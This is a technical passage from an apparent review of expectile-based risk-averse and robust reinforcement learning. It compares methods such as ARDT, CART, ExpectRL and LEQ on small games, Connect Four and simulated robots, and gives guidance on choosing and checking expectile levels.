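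A designer could avoid the confusion by setting separate levels for the robot and the rival. With the robot's level at 0.99 and the rival's at 0.5, the labels are 6.97 for north and 7.92 for south, close to the true averages of 7 and 8. Lowering only the rival's level would then show the effect of caution about the rival.

### Results in small games

Tang and colleagues use an expectile level of α = 0.01 by default. They first tested ARDT on three small games, with 100,000 recorded episodes that covered every possible sequence of moves. Both players in the recordings moved at random, but the adversary in the test played perfectly. When given a high target return, ARDT found the policy with the best worst-case return in all three games.

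In the first game, each player moves once. The policy's two actions have worst-case returns of 0 and 1, but either can return 6 if the adversary errs. With a target return of 6, Decision Transformer often picked the action with the lower worst-case return. ESPER also failed, because that action has the higher average return against random replies.

Setting Decision Transformer's target to the best worst-case return worked in the first game, where a target of about 1 gave a return of 1. It failed in the second game, the gambling example in which an adversary chooses the outcome of each gamble. With a target of 1, Decision Transformer still mixed the sure payment with the gamble that sometimes pays 1. ESPER did well in this game because the sure payment has both the highest average and the highest minimum.

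In the third game, which has several moves, only ARDT reached the best worst-case return. But when the adversary played at random a fifth of the time, ARDT averaged 5.21, only slightly more than Decision Transformer's 5.19. ESPER averaged 4.67.

### Connect Four

Connect Four is a harder test because no dataset covers more than a small part of the game. Tang and colleagues used a perfect-play program to create opponents of different strengths. A "30% optimal" opponent makes the program's move 30% of the time and a random one otherwise. The training data mixed games between weak players (30% optimal for the learner's side, 50% for the opponent's) with games between strong ones (90% for both). The policy always moved first.

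| Opponent in the test | Decision Transformer | ESPER | ARDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% optimal | 0.18 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| 50% optimal | −0.28 | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| 70% optimal | −0.57 | −0.42 | 0.02 |
| 100% optimal | −1.00 | −0.98 | −1.00 |

An average return of 0.55 against the weakest opponent means winning about 78 per cent of games if there are no draws. ARDT's largest gain over ESPER came against the 70% optimal opponent. Its lead against the 50% optimal opponent was 0.11, smaller than the reported spread of ARDT's results, 0.22.

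ARDT lost every game against a perfect opponent. On the standard board, the player who moves first can always force a win, so the best possible worst-case return is 1, and ARDT got −1. The perfect opponent was the only one in this test stronger than every opponent in the data. The table therefore shows that ARDT makes better use of mixed data, but it gives no evidence that ARDT is robust to an adversary stronger than any in the data.

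Another experiment gives some evidence of that. Tang and colleagues trained policies only on games between weak players, with recorded opponents that were 10% to 50% optimal, and tested them against a 50% optimal opponent. ARDT did better than Decision Transformer, most clearly when the test opponent was stronger than the recorded one.

### Simulated robots

The last set of tests used the simulated MuJoCo robots Hopper, Walker2D and HalfCheetah. At each step, the policy and the adversary both choose forces on the robot's joints, and the simulator applies a weighted sum of the two. The data came from policies and adversaries that had trained against each other online. Tang and colleagues dropped episodes with low returns, which probably removed many of the adversary's successes, and added episodes with random actions to widen coverage.

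They tested each trained policy against eight adversaries and reported the worst-case return over the eight, averaged over five training runs. The last word of each row label gives the share of random episodes in the data.

| Dataset | Decision Transformer | ESPER | ARDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, low | 112 | 67 | 478 |
| Hopper, medium | 330 | 103 | 482 |
| Hopper, high | 299 | 63 | 332 |
| Walker2D, low | 430 | 381 | 406 |
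| Walker2D, medium | 391 | 427 | 508 |
| Walker2D, high | 413 | 503 | 493 |
| HalfCheetah, low | 1416 | 1692 | 1509 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 1229 | 1726 | 1595 |
| HalfCheetah, high | 1493 | 1700 | 1766 |

ARDT has the highest number in five rows, ESPER in three and Decision Transformer in one. Some of the differences are small compared with the reported spreads. In the third Hopper row, for example, ARDT leads Decision Transformer by 33 points, while the spreads are 187 and 320. The difference in the first Hopper row is much clearer. On HalfCheetah, ESPER beat ARDT on two of the three datasets.

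ARDT's lead also depends on whether the transformer receives the adversary's past actions as input. In these results, it did not. When Tang and colleagues included them, each of the three methods came first on three datasets.

The theoretical case for success is weaker here than in the small games. With continuous forces, the record almost never contains two different replies to the same action in the same state, so the lower expectile is taken over replies in similar states. The episodes are 1,000 steps long, but the value networks train for only 50 rounds, which Tang and colleagues acknowledge is too few for worst-case values to propagate back to the start of an episode. A label early in an episode therefore reflects worst-case play for at most a few dozen steps and something close to average play after that.

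The test procedure was also generous to all three methods, because the researchers tried several target returns for each and kept the best. Someone with only recorded data couldn't do this.

For one dataset, Hopper with many random episodes, Tang and colleagues also measured returns with no adversary present. Decision Transformer averaged 809, ARDT 747 and ESPER 659. ARDT's return without an adversary was 62 points lower than Decision Transformer's, and its worst-case return was 33 points higher, but both differences are well within the spread between runs.

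### Lucky transitions in the upper expectile

In all of these games and robot tasks, the next state depends only on the current state and the two players' moves. If chance also affects the next state, ARDT's upper expectile becomes a problem because it treats a lucky transition as if the policy had chosen it. The target in step 2, r + L(s′, a′), can be high because the policy chose a good next action or because the next state happened to be favorable, and the loss doesn't distinguish between the two.

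Suppose there is no saboteur and the robot slides off the bridge by chance on 10 per cent of crossings. An upper expectile at level 0.99 multiplies the odds of a safe crossing by 99, which gives the bridge a value of 9.97 when the true average is 7. Lowering α increases this overestimate, because it raises the upper level 1 − α. A designer who lowers α to guard against an adversary therefore also makes the policy take more risks with chance accidents.

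The problem was known from implicit Q-learning, which also applies an upper expectile to the policy's actions. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* first considers training a single critic on an upper expectile of its targets, but rejects this because a high target may come from a lucky transition. It instead uses one function that takes the expectile over actions only and another that averages over next states with ordinary squared error. *Value Improved Actor Critic Algorithms* (2024) warns that the single-critic version can become risk-seeking in random environments, but uses it in its experiments because their environments are deterministic.

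### CART

Tang, Cheng and Kumar (2025), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling*, adapt this solution to games with an adversary. Their method, CART, adds a third function, V(s), for the value of a state before the policy acts. Training alternates between three updates:

1. Fit Q(s, a, b) to r + V(s′) with squared error, which averages over chance.
2. Fit L(s, a) to Q(s, a, b) with a lower expectile over the adversary's replies.
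3. Fit V(s) to L(s, a) with an upper expectile over the policy's own actions.

The first update removes the effect of chance before either expectile is applied. CART then relabels the data with L(s, a) and trains a Decision Transformer on it, as ARDT does.

Tang, Cheng and Kumar illustrate the difference with a small game. The policy has three actions, and two of them always pay 8. After the other action, the adversary chooses between two replies:

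- The first reply leads to state 1 with probability 0.9 and to state 2 with probability 0.1.
- The second reply always leads to state 2.

The policy then chooses among payoffs of 5, 5 and 0 in state 1, or 15, 1 and 2 in state 2. If it always takes the largest payoff, the adversary's first reply gives an average of 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 15 = 6 and the second gives 15. A good adversary picks the first reply, so the risky action is worth 6 and the policy should instead take one of the actions that guarantee 8.

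ARDT gets this wrong because, as α approaches 0, its upper expectile approaches the highest payoff that can follow each reply. That payoff is 15 for both replies, since the first also sometimes leads to state 2, so the risky action's label approaches 15 as well. At α = 0.01, with random play in the record, the label is about 12.4, so ARDT takes the risky action and averages at most 6 against a good adversary. At the same expectile levels, CART values state 1 at 4.97 and state 2 at 14.73. Averaging over chance gives the first reply a value of 5.95, and the final label is about 6.04, which is below 8.

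Tang, Cheng and Kumar tested CART on this game and four variants with different payoffs and probabilities. As in the small games for ARDT, the data contained 100,000 episodes of random play, and the test adversary played perfectly. Averaged over the five games, CART had a higher worst-case return than ARDT and Decision Transformer, and its results varied the least.

Another example is a three-stage game that ends with a reward of 25, 10 or −15. Every sequence of moves has some chance of ending with 25. Under ARDT's loss as written, every action's label therefore approaches 25 as α approaches 0, and the labels stop distinguishing good actions from bad. Working backwards through the game and averaging over chance gives worst-case returns of about 8.3 and 6.6 for the policy's two opening actions, and CART's labels approach these values.

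Randomness does not always make ARDT choose the wrong action. Tang and colleagues had tested it on one random game themselves, in which the better action had a 0.1 probability of leading to the worse action's outcomes. At its default level, ARDT averaged 0.90, the best possible result, compared with 0.49 for Decision Transformer and 0.11 for ESPER. An error in the labels matters only if it changes which action has the highest label.

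CART's games are tiny, and their data covers every possible episode. Tang, Cheng and Kumar suggest simple forms of poker as a next step. CART is also risk-neutral about chance, because its first update is an average. It would choose an even gamble on 0 or 17, which averages 8.5, over a sure 8. A designer who also wants caution about bad luck could replace the squared error in the first update with the loss for a lower expectile, whose level is set separately.

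## What happens when the level is varied

Expectile levels between about 0.1 and 0.4 have usually given the best results in experiments. In theory, lowering the level gives up some average return for protection against bad outcomes, but in many tasks levels in this range raised both the average and the worst-case return. Levels of 0.05 or less have worked mainly in small tasks.

A lower level can change a policy's results in three ways:

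- The policy becomes more cautious about outcomes. This is the intended effect, and it should lower the average return or leave it unchanged.
- The critic overestimates less, so the policy improves in general.
- The learner explores less or learns more slowly, so the policy gets worse in general.

### Small games with known answers

Tang and colleagues varied ARDT's level in two of their small games, training ten times per level and testing the policies against a perfect adversary. Lower levels gave higher returns in both games, and at level 0.5 the results were close to ESPER's. In the game where each player moves once, the policy has no later moves for the upper expectile to act on, so the improvement comes from caution about the adversary. ARDT learns from fixed recordings, which here cover every possible episode, so exploration can't explain the improvement.

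They also ran two variants of these games. In one, the better action sometimes becomes the worse one by chance. The other has several moves, and the adversary plays at random a fifth of the time. The table gives average returns, with the reported spread in brackets.

| Level | One-move game with chance | Several-move game, adversary 20% random |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.23 (0.20) | 4.51 (0.10) |
| 0.2 | 0.82 (0.08) | 4.75 (0.32) |
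| 0.1 | 0.89 (0.01) | 5.20 (0.02) |
| 0.05 | 0.91 (0.04) | 5.19 (0.02) |
| 0.01 | 0.90 (0.04) | 5.21 (0.04) |

Against a perfect adversary, the better action in the one-move game averages 0.9 and the other action returns 0. An average of 0.23 therefore means the policy took the better action about a quarter of the time, and an average of 0.82 means it did so about nine times in ten. Lowering the level from 0.1 to 0.01 has no effect because both levels are on the same side of the switching level.

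In the several-move game, the return also levels off at 0.1 and below. The spread is largest at 0.2, as one would expect if some training runs had switched policies and others had not. At 0.3, ARDT scored slightly less than ESPER's 4.67, so the return may not rise steadily as the level falls from 0.5.

Patel and colleagues ran a similar check on their short chain of risky and steady actions. They calculated the expectile of every fixed plan, then trained policies at several levels, with five runs of 50,000 updates and 64 episodes per update. Training found the best plan at every level they tried, so in tasks this small, the learned policy matches the one the theory predicts.

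### Opponents weaker than the level assumes

In Connect Four, Tang and colleagues tested ARDT against an opponent that played at random half the time, again with ten runs per level. As they lowered the level from 0.5, the average return rose and then dropped. At 0.01 the policy still beat Decision Transformer but did worse than at moderate levels. They conclude that 0.01 is too conservative for such a weak opponent.

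An example shows how this could happen. Suppose one in ten of the recorded replies to move A leads to a loss, five in ten of the replies to move B do, and all other replies lead to a win. With 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the labels are:

| Level | Move A | Move B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.38 | −0.60 |
| 0.01 | −0.83 | −0.98 |

Both moves lose to a perfect opponent, but A is much better against one who often misses the winning reply. The labels differ by almost 1 at level 0.2 but by only 0.15 at 0.01, a gap that errors in the value network could easily hide.

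Other causes are possible. Lowering ARDT's level also raises the upper expectile over the policy's own moves, so at 0.01 the labels are computed as if the policy played almost perfectly, which it doesn't. The data also cover only a small part of the game, so an extreme expectile may depend on a handful of recorded games. Repeating the sweep against stronger opponents could test Tang and colleagues' explanation. If excess caution is the cause, the best level should fall as the opponent improves.

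The experiments on the simulated Hopper robot compared methods but not expectile levels. ARDT's return fell 96 points less than Decision Transformer's between the test without an adversary and the worst case. But about two-thirds of that difference comes from ARDT's lower return without an adversary, so the size of the drop is a poor measure of robustness.

### Average and worst-case returns of simulated robots

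Clavier and colleagues tested expectile levels of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 on simulated robots whose masses and friction differed between test environments. They varied one, two or three parameters, giving 10, 100 or 1,000 environments, and trained ten policies per method and task. The number after a robot's name is how many parameters vary. In Ant2, for example, these are the torso mass and the mass of one leg.

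In the first experiments, policies were trained only in the normal environment. With the best level for each task, ExpectRL had a higher worst-case return than TD3 in all 15 tasks and a higher average return across the environments in 13 tasks. On Walker1, where only friction varies, the worst-case return rose from 680 with TD3 to 2,770 with ExpectRL, and the average rose from 3,120 to 3,660. Both increased, which suggests that the level does more than trade average return for worst-case return.

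The robustness theorem for the nested expectile doesn't cover these gains, because the simulator is deterministic. A more accurate critic is a likelier explanation.

In the second test, the policies trained across the varied environments. The table compares domain randomisation alone, domain randomisation with ExpectRL, and M2TD3, a version of TD3 that trains against the most damaging environment parameters it can find. Each entry gives the average return over the environments followed by the lowest, in thousands.

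| Task | Randomisation | Randomisation with ExpectRL | M2TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant1 | 5.25 / 3.51 | 4.84 / 3.36 | 4.51 / 3.84 |
| Ant2 | 6.32 / 1.64 | 5.63 / 2.72 | 5.44 / 4.13 |
| Ant3 | 3.62 / −0.32 | 2.86 / 0.28 | 2.66 / 0.10 |
| HalfCheetah1 | 5.93 / 3.19 | 5.30 / 2.86 | 3.89 / 3.14 |
| HalfCheetah2 | 5.79 / 2.12 | 5.25 / 1.77 | 4.35 / 2.61 |
| HalfCheetah3 | 5.54 / 1.09 | 4.52 / 1.02 | 3.79 / 0.93 |
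| Hopper1 | 2.57 / 0.53 | 2.58 / 0.64 | 2.68 / 0.62 |
| Hopper2 | 1.89 / 0.47 | 2.53 / 0.55 | 2.51 / 0.53 |
| Hopper3 | 1.50 / 0.21 | 2.21 / 0.39 | 0.85 / 0.28 |
| Walker1 | 3.59 / 2.19 | 3.77 / 3.41 | 3.70 / 2.83 |
| Walker2 | 4.54 / 2.31 | 4.75 / 2.74 | 4.72 / 3.14 |
| Walker3 | 4.48 / 1.32 | 4.39 / 1.14 | 4.27 / 1.34 |
| HumanoidStandup1 | 112 / 96 | 121 / 104 | 108 / 93 |
| HumanoidStandup2 | 106 / 73 | 123 / 86 | 97 / 65 |
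| HumanoidStandup3 | 104 / 54 | 112 / 84 | 109 / 62 |

The Ant2 results follow the pattern one would expect from an objective between the average and the minimum. Adding the expectile to randomisation lowers average return by 690 points and raises worst-case return by 1,080. M2TD3 lowers the average by another 190 and raises the worst case by another 1,410, so it is the better choice here for anyone who cares about bad environments.

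Ant2 is the only one of the 15 tasks with this pattern. In six tasks (Hopper2, Hopper3, Walker1 and the three HumanoidStandup tasks), the combination beats both alternatives on both measures. In five others (Ant1, Walker3 and the three HalfCheetah tasks), it is worse than plain randomisation on both. An intermediate level can be worse on both even when training works perfectly, because an expectile also depends on how often low returns occur. Clavier and colleagues instead argue that Hopper and HumanoidStandup are unstable, so avoiding disasters also raises the average. They attribute the lower averages on HalfCheetah2 and HalfCheetah3 in the first test to a need for more exploration.

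Many of the differences are small compared with the reported spreads. On Hopper1, the three worst-case returns differ by at most 110 points, while the spreads are 200 to 450. On Ant2, the worst-case differences are clear, but the average returns of the combination and M2TD3 are too close to tell which is higher.

The comparison also favours ExpectRL, because Clavier and colleagues tuned its level for each task. If four levels are equally good and their measured results vary independently around the same value, the best of the four will look, on average, about one standard error better than it is. On Walker1 the combination's average is 180 points above plain randomisation's, with a reported spread of 890. Clavier and colleagues also don't say whether both numbers in an entry come from the same level, so a single policy might not achieve both.

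The best levels show some sign of the intended trade-off. With randomisation, the level with the highest worst-case return was lower than the level with the highest average return in seven of the 15 tasks, and the same in the other eight. On Ant2, for example, 0.2 was best for the worst case and 0.3 for the average. Level 0.3 was most often the best on each measure, and 0.5 was never the best on either.

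### Lower levels as a correction for errors

Another experiment by Clavier and colleagues leaves almost no room for a trade-off. They trained and tested policies in the same normal environment, with ten runs of 3 million steps for each method and 30 test episodes per run. These are the average returns in thousands:

| Robot | One critic, level 0.5 | One critic, best level | TD3 with two critics |
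|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1.90 | 4.46 | 3.65 |
| HalfCheetah | 10.36 | 10.42 | 10.91 |
| Hopper | 2.02 | 3.10 | 2.88 |
| Walker | 2.35 | 3.22 | 2.95 |
| HumanoidStandup | 108.7 | 119.7 | 110.1 |

The best level was 0.2 or 0.3 for Ant, Hopper and Walker, and 0.4 for HalfCheetah and HumanoidStandup. On Ant, lowering the level more than doubled the average return. Nothing changed between training and testing, so caution about changed masses can't explain this gain. TD3's second critic, which is meant to correct overestimation, also raised the average return on every robot, so the lower level probably corrects overestimation too. Clavier and colleagues infer this from the returns and did not measure the critics' bias.

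On HalfCheetah, levels 0.4 and 0.5 gave almost the same average return, but the reported spread fell from 540 points at 0.4 to 130 at 0.5. The authors conclude that this robot needs no pessimism. However, TD3 with two critics is also pessimistic and did best on this robot, so how the correction is made may matter more than its direction.

A lower expectile can also protect against errors in a learned model of the environment. Park and Lee (2025), in *Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Lower Expectile Q-Learning*, use it this way in a method called LEQ, which learns from recorded data:

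1. Train several models to predict the next state and reward from the recorded transitions.
2. Let the policy act in these models for ten steps, choosing one of the models at random at each step.
3. Estimate the return from each imagined state by averaging estimates that use between one and ten imagined rewards before relying on the critic.
4. Train the critic on these estimates with a lower expectile, and on the recorded transitions with ordinary squared error.
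5. Train the policy to raise the imagined returns, giving more weight to those below the critic's estimate.

The expectile is taken mainly over the differences between the models' predictions. If one model predicts that a shortcut is open and another predicts a wall, a low level gives more weight to the prediction of a wall. Recorded transitions have no such model error, so they get the ordinary loss.

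Park and Lee tested levels 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 on 37 tasks, with five runs per task, or three where the policy received only camera images as input. The table shows the number of tasks on which each level performed best.

| Benchmark | Level 0.1 | Level 0.3 | Level 0.4 | Level 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze: a walking robot in mazes | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| D4RL: simulated locomotion | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
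| NeoRL: simulated locomotion | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| V-D4RL: locomotion from images | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 |

The scores are ordinary averages, so a lower level helped by making the value estimates more accurate, not by protecting against rare bad outcomes. The best level was 0.1, the lowest tried, in 20 of the 37 tasks, so the best setting for some of these tasks may be lower. The best level depended on the data as well as the robot. For D4RL's Walker2d, it was 0.1 for the random recordings and 0.5 for the recordings from a policy's training history.

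In the mazes, Park and Lee also replaced the expectile with the penalty from MOBILE, an earlier method that lowers values where several critics disagree. The sum of the success rates over the eight mazes fell from 462 to 339, out of a possible 800. Both versions are pessimistic and had tuned settings, so the result suggests that an expectile is a better form of pessimism for this purpose.

No level can correct an error that all the models share. In the medium-sized mazes, every learned model predicted that the robot could walk through certain walls. None of the imagined episodes contained a collision with those walls, so reweighting the episodes could not make one more likely. LEQ's success rate varied widely between runs in these mazes. On some locomotion tasks, the models also failed to predict falls, and the policy's return sometimes dropped suddenly to zero during training.

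An upper expectile has the opposite problem, because raising the level brings back overestimation. *QHyer* (Lei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a transformer to predict an upper expectile of the recorded actions' estimated values, so that the prediction approaches the highest value in the data. Suppose that all the actions in a state are equally good and the estimates have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The 0.9-expectile of the estimates is then 0.86 too high, and the 0.99-expectile is 1.72 too high. When the actions do differ in value, a level closer to 1 better approximates the value of the best action, but errors also raise the estimate more.

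### When a level is too low

Luo and Delage designed tasks in which caution is easy to see. In their version of LunarLander, where the policy lands a spacecraft, every step in the right half of the screen adds random noise to the reward. The noise averages zero, so avoiding that half does not raise the average return. They did the same with a cart that balances a pole, adding noise whenever the cart is more than 0.01 to the right of the centre.

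The experiments compared expectile levels of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and 0.3 was chosen for the lander task and 0.4 for the pole task. Over ten runs, the cautious policies spent more time away from the noise than a risk-neutral version. The cautious lander policy also had a higher average return over its worst three episodes out of 15.

Levels this close to 1/2 can have a large effect because the nested expectile applies at every step. The lander's noise has a standard deviation of 3 before Luo and Delage clip it at ±6. At level 0.3, the noise's expectile is about −1, so without discounting, a hundred steps in the right half lower the value by about 100 points. At level 0.05, the same steps would lower it by about 330.

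The pole normally earns 1 per step, and its noise has a standard deviation of 10, clipped at ±20. These are the values of one step in the noisy region:

| Level | Expectile of the noise | Value of the step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.4 | −1.6 | −0.6 |
| 0.2 | −5.4 | −4.4 |

At expectile levels of 0.4 or below, balancing the pole in the noisy region has a lower value than letting it fall, which ends the episode. This doesn't affect a policy that can already keep the cart on the quiet side. But a policy still in training that keeps drifting into the noisy region might learn to end the episode early, and then might never learn to balance.

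Luo and Delage report that performance on these two tasks got worse when the level was very small. They suggest this happens because the learner's early estimates are uncertain, and strong caution about them discourages exploration. They report no separate measurement of exploration, so this explanation is a guess.

A level of 0.05 did not cause this problem in two small grid worlds, where the learner stores a separate value for each state and action. One is a maze in which each step gives a reward of −1 and the short route crosses a cell with a random reward between −20 and 20. At level 0.05 that random reward has an expectile of about −17, so a detour is worth taking if it adds no more than 15 steps. The cautious learners found the longer, safer route.

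Patel and colleagues trained policies to optimize the expectile of the total return on three simulated robots, with five runs per setting. Their levels of 0.65, 0.80 and 0.90 for costs correspond to levels of 0.35, 0.20 and 0.10 for returns. The table gives the average return and its standard deviation over test episodes, and includes results for REINFORCE, a standard policy gradient method that optimizes the average return.

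| Training objective | Reacher | Hopper | InvertedPendulum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average return (REINFORCE) | −28.5 ± 3.6 | 340 ± 130 | 997.9 ± 39.0 |
| Expectile at level 0.35 | −18.3 ± 2.9 | 1,000 ± 264 | 947.0 ± 131.9 |
| Expectile at level 0.20 | −19.0 ± 2.8 | 909 ± 213 | 999.0 ± 21.6 |
| Expectile at level 0.10 | −20.5 ± 2.8 | 1,055 ± 656 | 999.6 ± 11.3 |

On InvertedPendulum, more cautious levels give a higher average return. The policy earns a reward for every step the pole stays upright, up to a maximum of 1,000. Episodes go badly when the pole falls early, so preventing early falls also raises the average. On Hopper, the average return shows no clear trend, and REINFORCE never learned a reasonable policy.

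Patel and colleagues' method has no critic that could overestimate, so the second explanation doesn't apply to their results. They suggest that giving more weight to bad episodes may help the policy learn, but say they have no theoretical justification for this. The comparison with REINFORCE might also reflect other differences between the algorithms. At level 1/2 their gradient subtracts the mean return from each episode's return, which basic REINFORCE doesn't do, so their method at 1/2 would be a better point of comparison.

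The Reacher results show that training at a level doesn't always give the best policy for that level. The policy trained at 0.1 has a 0.1-expectile of −22.97. Patel and colleagues don't report this number for the policy trained at 0.35, but its mean and standard deviation give a lower bound. Under the worst-case model for level 0.1, the factors that multiply the probabilities differ by at most a factor of 9, and their average is 1. Their standard deviation is therefore at most 4/3. The gap between the mean and the expectile is the size of the covariance between the factors and the return, which can't exceed the product of their standard deviations. The 0.1-expectile of the policy trained at 0.35 is therefore at least

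−18.26 − (4/3) × 2.87 = −22.09

So the policy trained at 0.35 is better than the one trained at 0.1 even when both are measured by the 0.1-expectile, apart from sampling error. The difference is therefore not the trade-off that lowering the level is meant to produce. Training at 0.1 probably worked less well because its gradient depends more heavily on the worst episodes in each batch, which makes it noisier.

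### Separating the three explanations

The table shows which explanations could account for the effect of the level in each experiment.

| Experiment | More caution about outcomes | Less overestimation | Changed exploration or learning speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues, one-move game | Yes | Unlikely, with complete data | No, the data are fixed |
| Clavier and colleagues, normal environment | Hardly, nothing changes in the test | Yes | Yes |
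| Clavier and colleagues, varied environments | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Park and Lee, recorded data | No, the scores are averages | Yes | Learning speed only |
| Luo and Delage, noisy regions | Yes | Possibly | Yes, at very low levels |
| Patel and colleagues, total return | Yes | No, there is no critic | Yes |

Zero-mean noise is a good test of caution, but it doesn't completely rule out critic error as a reason for avoiding the noise. The critic's estimates have larger errors in a noisy region, and a policy that follows the highest estimates may be drawn there. A low level would then keep the policy out partly by correcting that mistake. One test for this is whether the risk-neutral policy visits the region more often with the noise than without it.

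Overestimation is easiest to measure in a deterministic simulator. There, the nested expectile for a fixed deterministic policy equals the discounted return, so any gap between that return and the critic's estimate is an error. Researchers could plot this gap next to the average and worst-case returns at each level. They could also vary the level in a version of TD3 that keeps both critics. If most of the benefit of a lower level disappears, the lower level was mainly reducing overestimation, as the second critic does.

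To test whether lack of exploration explains the poor results at very low levels, researchers could let one policy collect the data and train a learner at each level on it. If the very low levels still do badly, lack of exploration isn't the main cause. Researchers could also evaluate every trained policy at every level, as in the Reacher calculation. The policy trained at 0.1 should have the highest 0.1-expectile, and if it doesn't, its low average return is at least partly a failure of training.

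## Choosing a level and checking the choice

Because a level's effect depends on how often bad outcomes occur in the data, a designer can work out a sensible range of levels before training and then choose among them by testing:

1. Name what varies: chance events, an adversary's replies or the environment.
2. Estimate how often the harmful event or reply occurs in the data.
3. Convert candidate levels into odds multipliers, to see what each level does to that frequency.
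4. Train at several levels, spaced evenly in the logarithm of the multiplier.
5. Test each policy against adversaries of several strengths that played no part in its training.
6. Report each policy's average and worst-case return together.
7. Choose by a rule written down before the tests, such as the highest average return that meets a worst-case floor.

### From a frequency to a range of levels

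Suppose an adversary can make a reply that cuts a policy's return from 10 to 0, and the policy could instead take a guaranteed return of 6. The adversary makes this reply 10 per cent of the time in one dataset and 1 per cent of the time in another. Each expectile level raises the odds of the reply, and the table shows the resulting frequency.

| Level | Odds multiplier | Recorded frequency 10% | Recorded frequency 1% |
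|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 10% | 1% |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 21% | 2.3% |
| 0.2 | 4 | 31% | 3.9% |
| 0.1 | 9 | 50% | 8.3% |
| 0.05 | 19 | 68% | 16% |
| 0.01 | 99 | 92% | 50% |

The sure 6 is the better choice once the raised frequency exceeds 40 per cent. Reaching that frequency takes a multiplier of 6 in the first dataset and 66 in the second, so the switching levels are 1/7 and 1/67. A designer who found that a level of 0.1 worked on the first dataset and reused it on the second would get a policy that takes the risk, even though the adversary can make the same reply in both cases.

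The designer can also start with the frequency to guard against and calculate the level from it. The multiplier is the odds at that frequency divided by the recorded odds. To prepare for an adversary who makes the reply half the time, the designer sets the level equal to the recorded frequency, here 0.1 or 0.01. To prepare for one who makes it 80 per cent of the time, the designer lowers these levels to about 0.027 and 0.0025.

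The relevant frequency is how often the reply follows a particular action in a particular kind of state. A reply that makes up 10 per cent of a whole dataset may be common in some states and absent from others. Where the data doesn't include the reply, no expectile level can protect the policy against it, and the designer needs new data, for example from an adversary who makes the reply on purpose.

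With a fixed dataset, the learned policy depends on how often the reply occurs in the data, so a count is enough. An online learner trains on new episodes, and a pilot sample gives only an estimate of how often the reply will occur in them. If the reply occurs in 10 of 1,000 pilot episodes, a 95 per cent confidence interval for its true frequency runs from about 0.5 to 1.8 per cent. The switching level could then be anywhere from about 1/134 to 1/37, so the sweep should cover that range.

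Tripling the multiplier each time gives 1, 3, 9, 27 and 81, or levels of 0.5, 0.25, 0.1, 0.036 and 0.012. Evenly spaced levels such as 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 only reach a multiplier of 9, so they would miss the switch in the second dataset. If the policy's behaviour changes between two neighbouring levels, another run between them locates the change more closely. The effect of a nested expectile compounds over the steps of an episode, so it makes sense to start with smaller increases when episodes are long. Raising the multiplier by half each time gives levels of 0.5, 0.4, 0.31, 0.23 and 0.16.

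### Testing and choosing

It helps to test each policy without an adversary, against an adversary like the recorded one, and against several stronger ones. The strongest test is usually an adversary trained against the finished policy, since one trained against an earlier policy may miss new weaknesses. The designer should also save some adversaries for a final test of the chosen policy, since the best of several results is usually partly luck.

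The worst-case return has its own bias, because the lowest of many noisy averages is usually too low. Clavier and colleagues report the lowest of up to 1,000 averages, each over 30 episodes. If all 1,000 environments were equally hard, the lowest average would still fall below the true value by about 0.6 standard deviations of a single episode's return. With 10 environments, the gap would be about 0.3. The bias makes policies with variable returns look less robust than they are. Running new episodes in the environment that scored lowest and reporting their average corrects this.

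The results on Ant2, the walking robot with two varying masses, show why the rule should be fixed before anyone sees the returns. Suppose the rule is to choose the method with the highest average return among those whose worst-case return meets a floor. A floor of 1,500 would select plain domain randomisation, 2,500 would select randomisation with the expectile, and 4,000 would select M2TD3. Someone who set the floor after seeing the returns could justify any of the three.

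The floor on worst-case return should come from the task, such as the lowest return at which a robot stays upright. It is safer to require the lower end of the worst-case return's confidence interval to meet the floor. The expected and worst-case returns must come from the same policy. If no expectile level meets the floor, the designer should look for better data or another training method rather than accept the closest level.

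### Sampling error at low levels

Low levels give more weight to rare outcomes, so their expectiles can be hard to estimate. Patel and colleagues prove a bound for an expectile m estimated from n independent returns R:

mean squared error ≤ β² × E[(R − m)²] / n

The squared odds multiplier, β², is 81 at level 0.1 and 9,801 at level 0.01. For the same spread of returns around the expectile, the same guarantee therefore requires 121 times as many episodes at level 0.01 as at level 0.1.

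Patel and colleagues also prove that no estimator can have an error that shrinks faster than 1/√n in general. They note that this does not show that the bound depends on the level in the best possible way, so the actual error may be much smaller. Holzmann and Klar (2015), in *Expectile Asymptotics*, derive the error for large samples. If w is α for returns above m and 1 − α for returns below it, then

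mean squared error ≈ E[w²(R − m)²] / (n × E[w]²)

The table shows how many episodes each of the two formulas requires for a typical error of 1 when a policy returns 10 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails.

| Failure frequency | Level | Episodes by the bound | Episodes by the large-sample formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 | 2,025 | 69 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 742,000 | 6 |
| 1% | 0.1 | 124 | 59 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 245,000 | 631 |

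The 6 in the second row is too optimistic. At level 0.01, this policy's expectile is close to 0 for almost any plausible failure rate, so a large sample gives an accurate estimate. But more than half of six-episode samples contain no failures, and the estimate is then 10.

With two outcomes, the large-sample error is greatest when the level equals the failure frequency. Designers may often want this level because it prepares a policy for failures to happen half the time. Reducing the typical error to 1 at this level takes between six and seven failures on average, whether the data contain 69 episodes or 631. Halving the error takes four times as many failures. The number of failures in the data is therefore a better guide to accuracy than the number of episodes.

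Low levels require fewer extra episodes when returns vary smoothly. For normally distributed returns, estimating the expectile takes about 1.5 times as many episodes at level 0.1 as estimating the mean, and 4.8 times as many at level 0.01, according to the large-sample formula. Holzmann and Klar show that the usual normal approximation fails if the expectile equals a return that has positive probability, such as the 0 for a draw in a board game. Confidence intervals based on that approximation can then be wrong.

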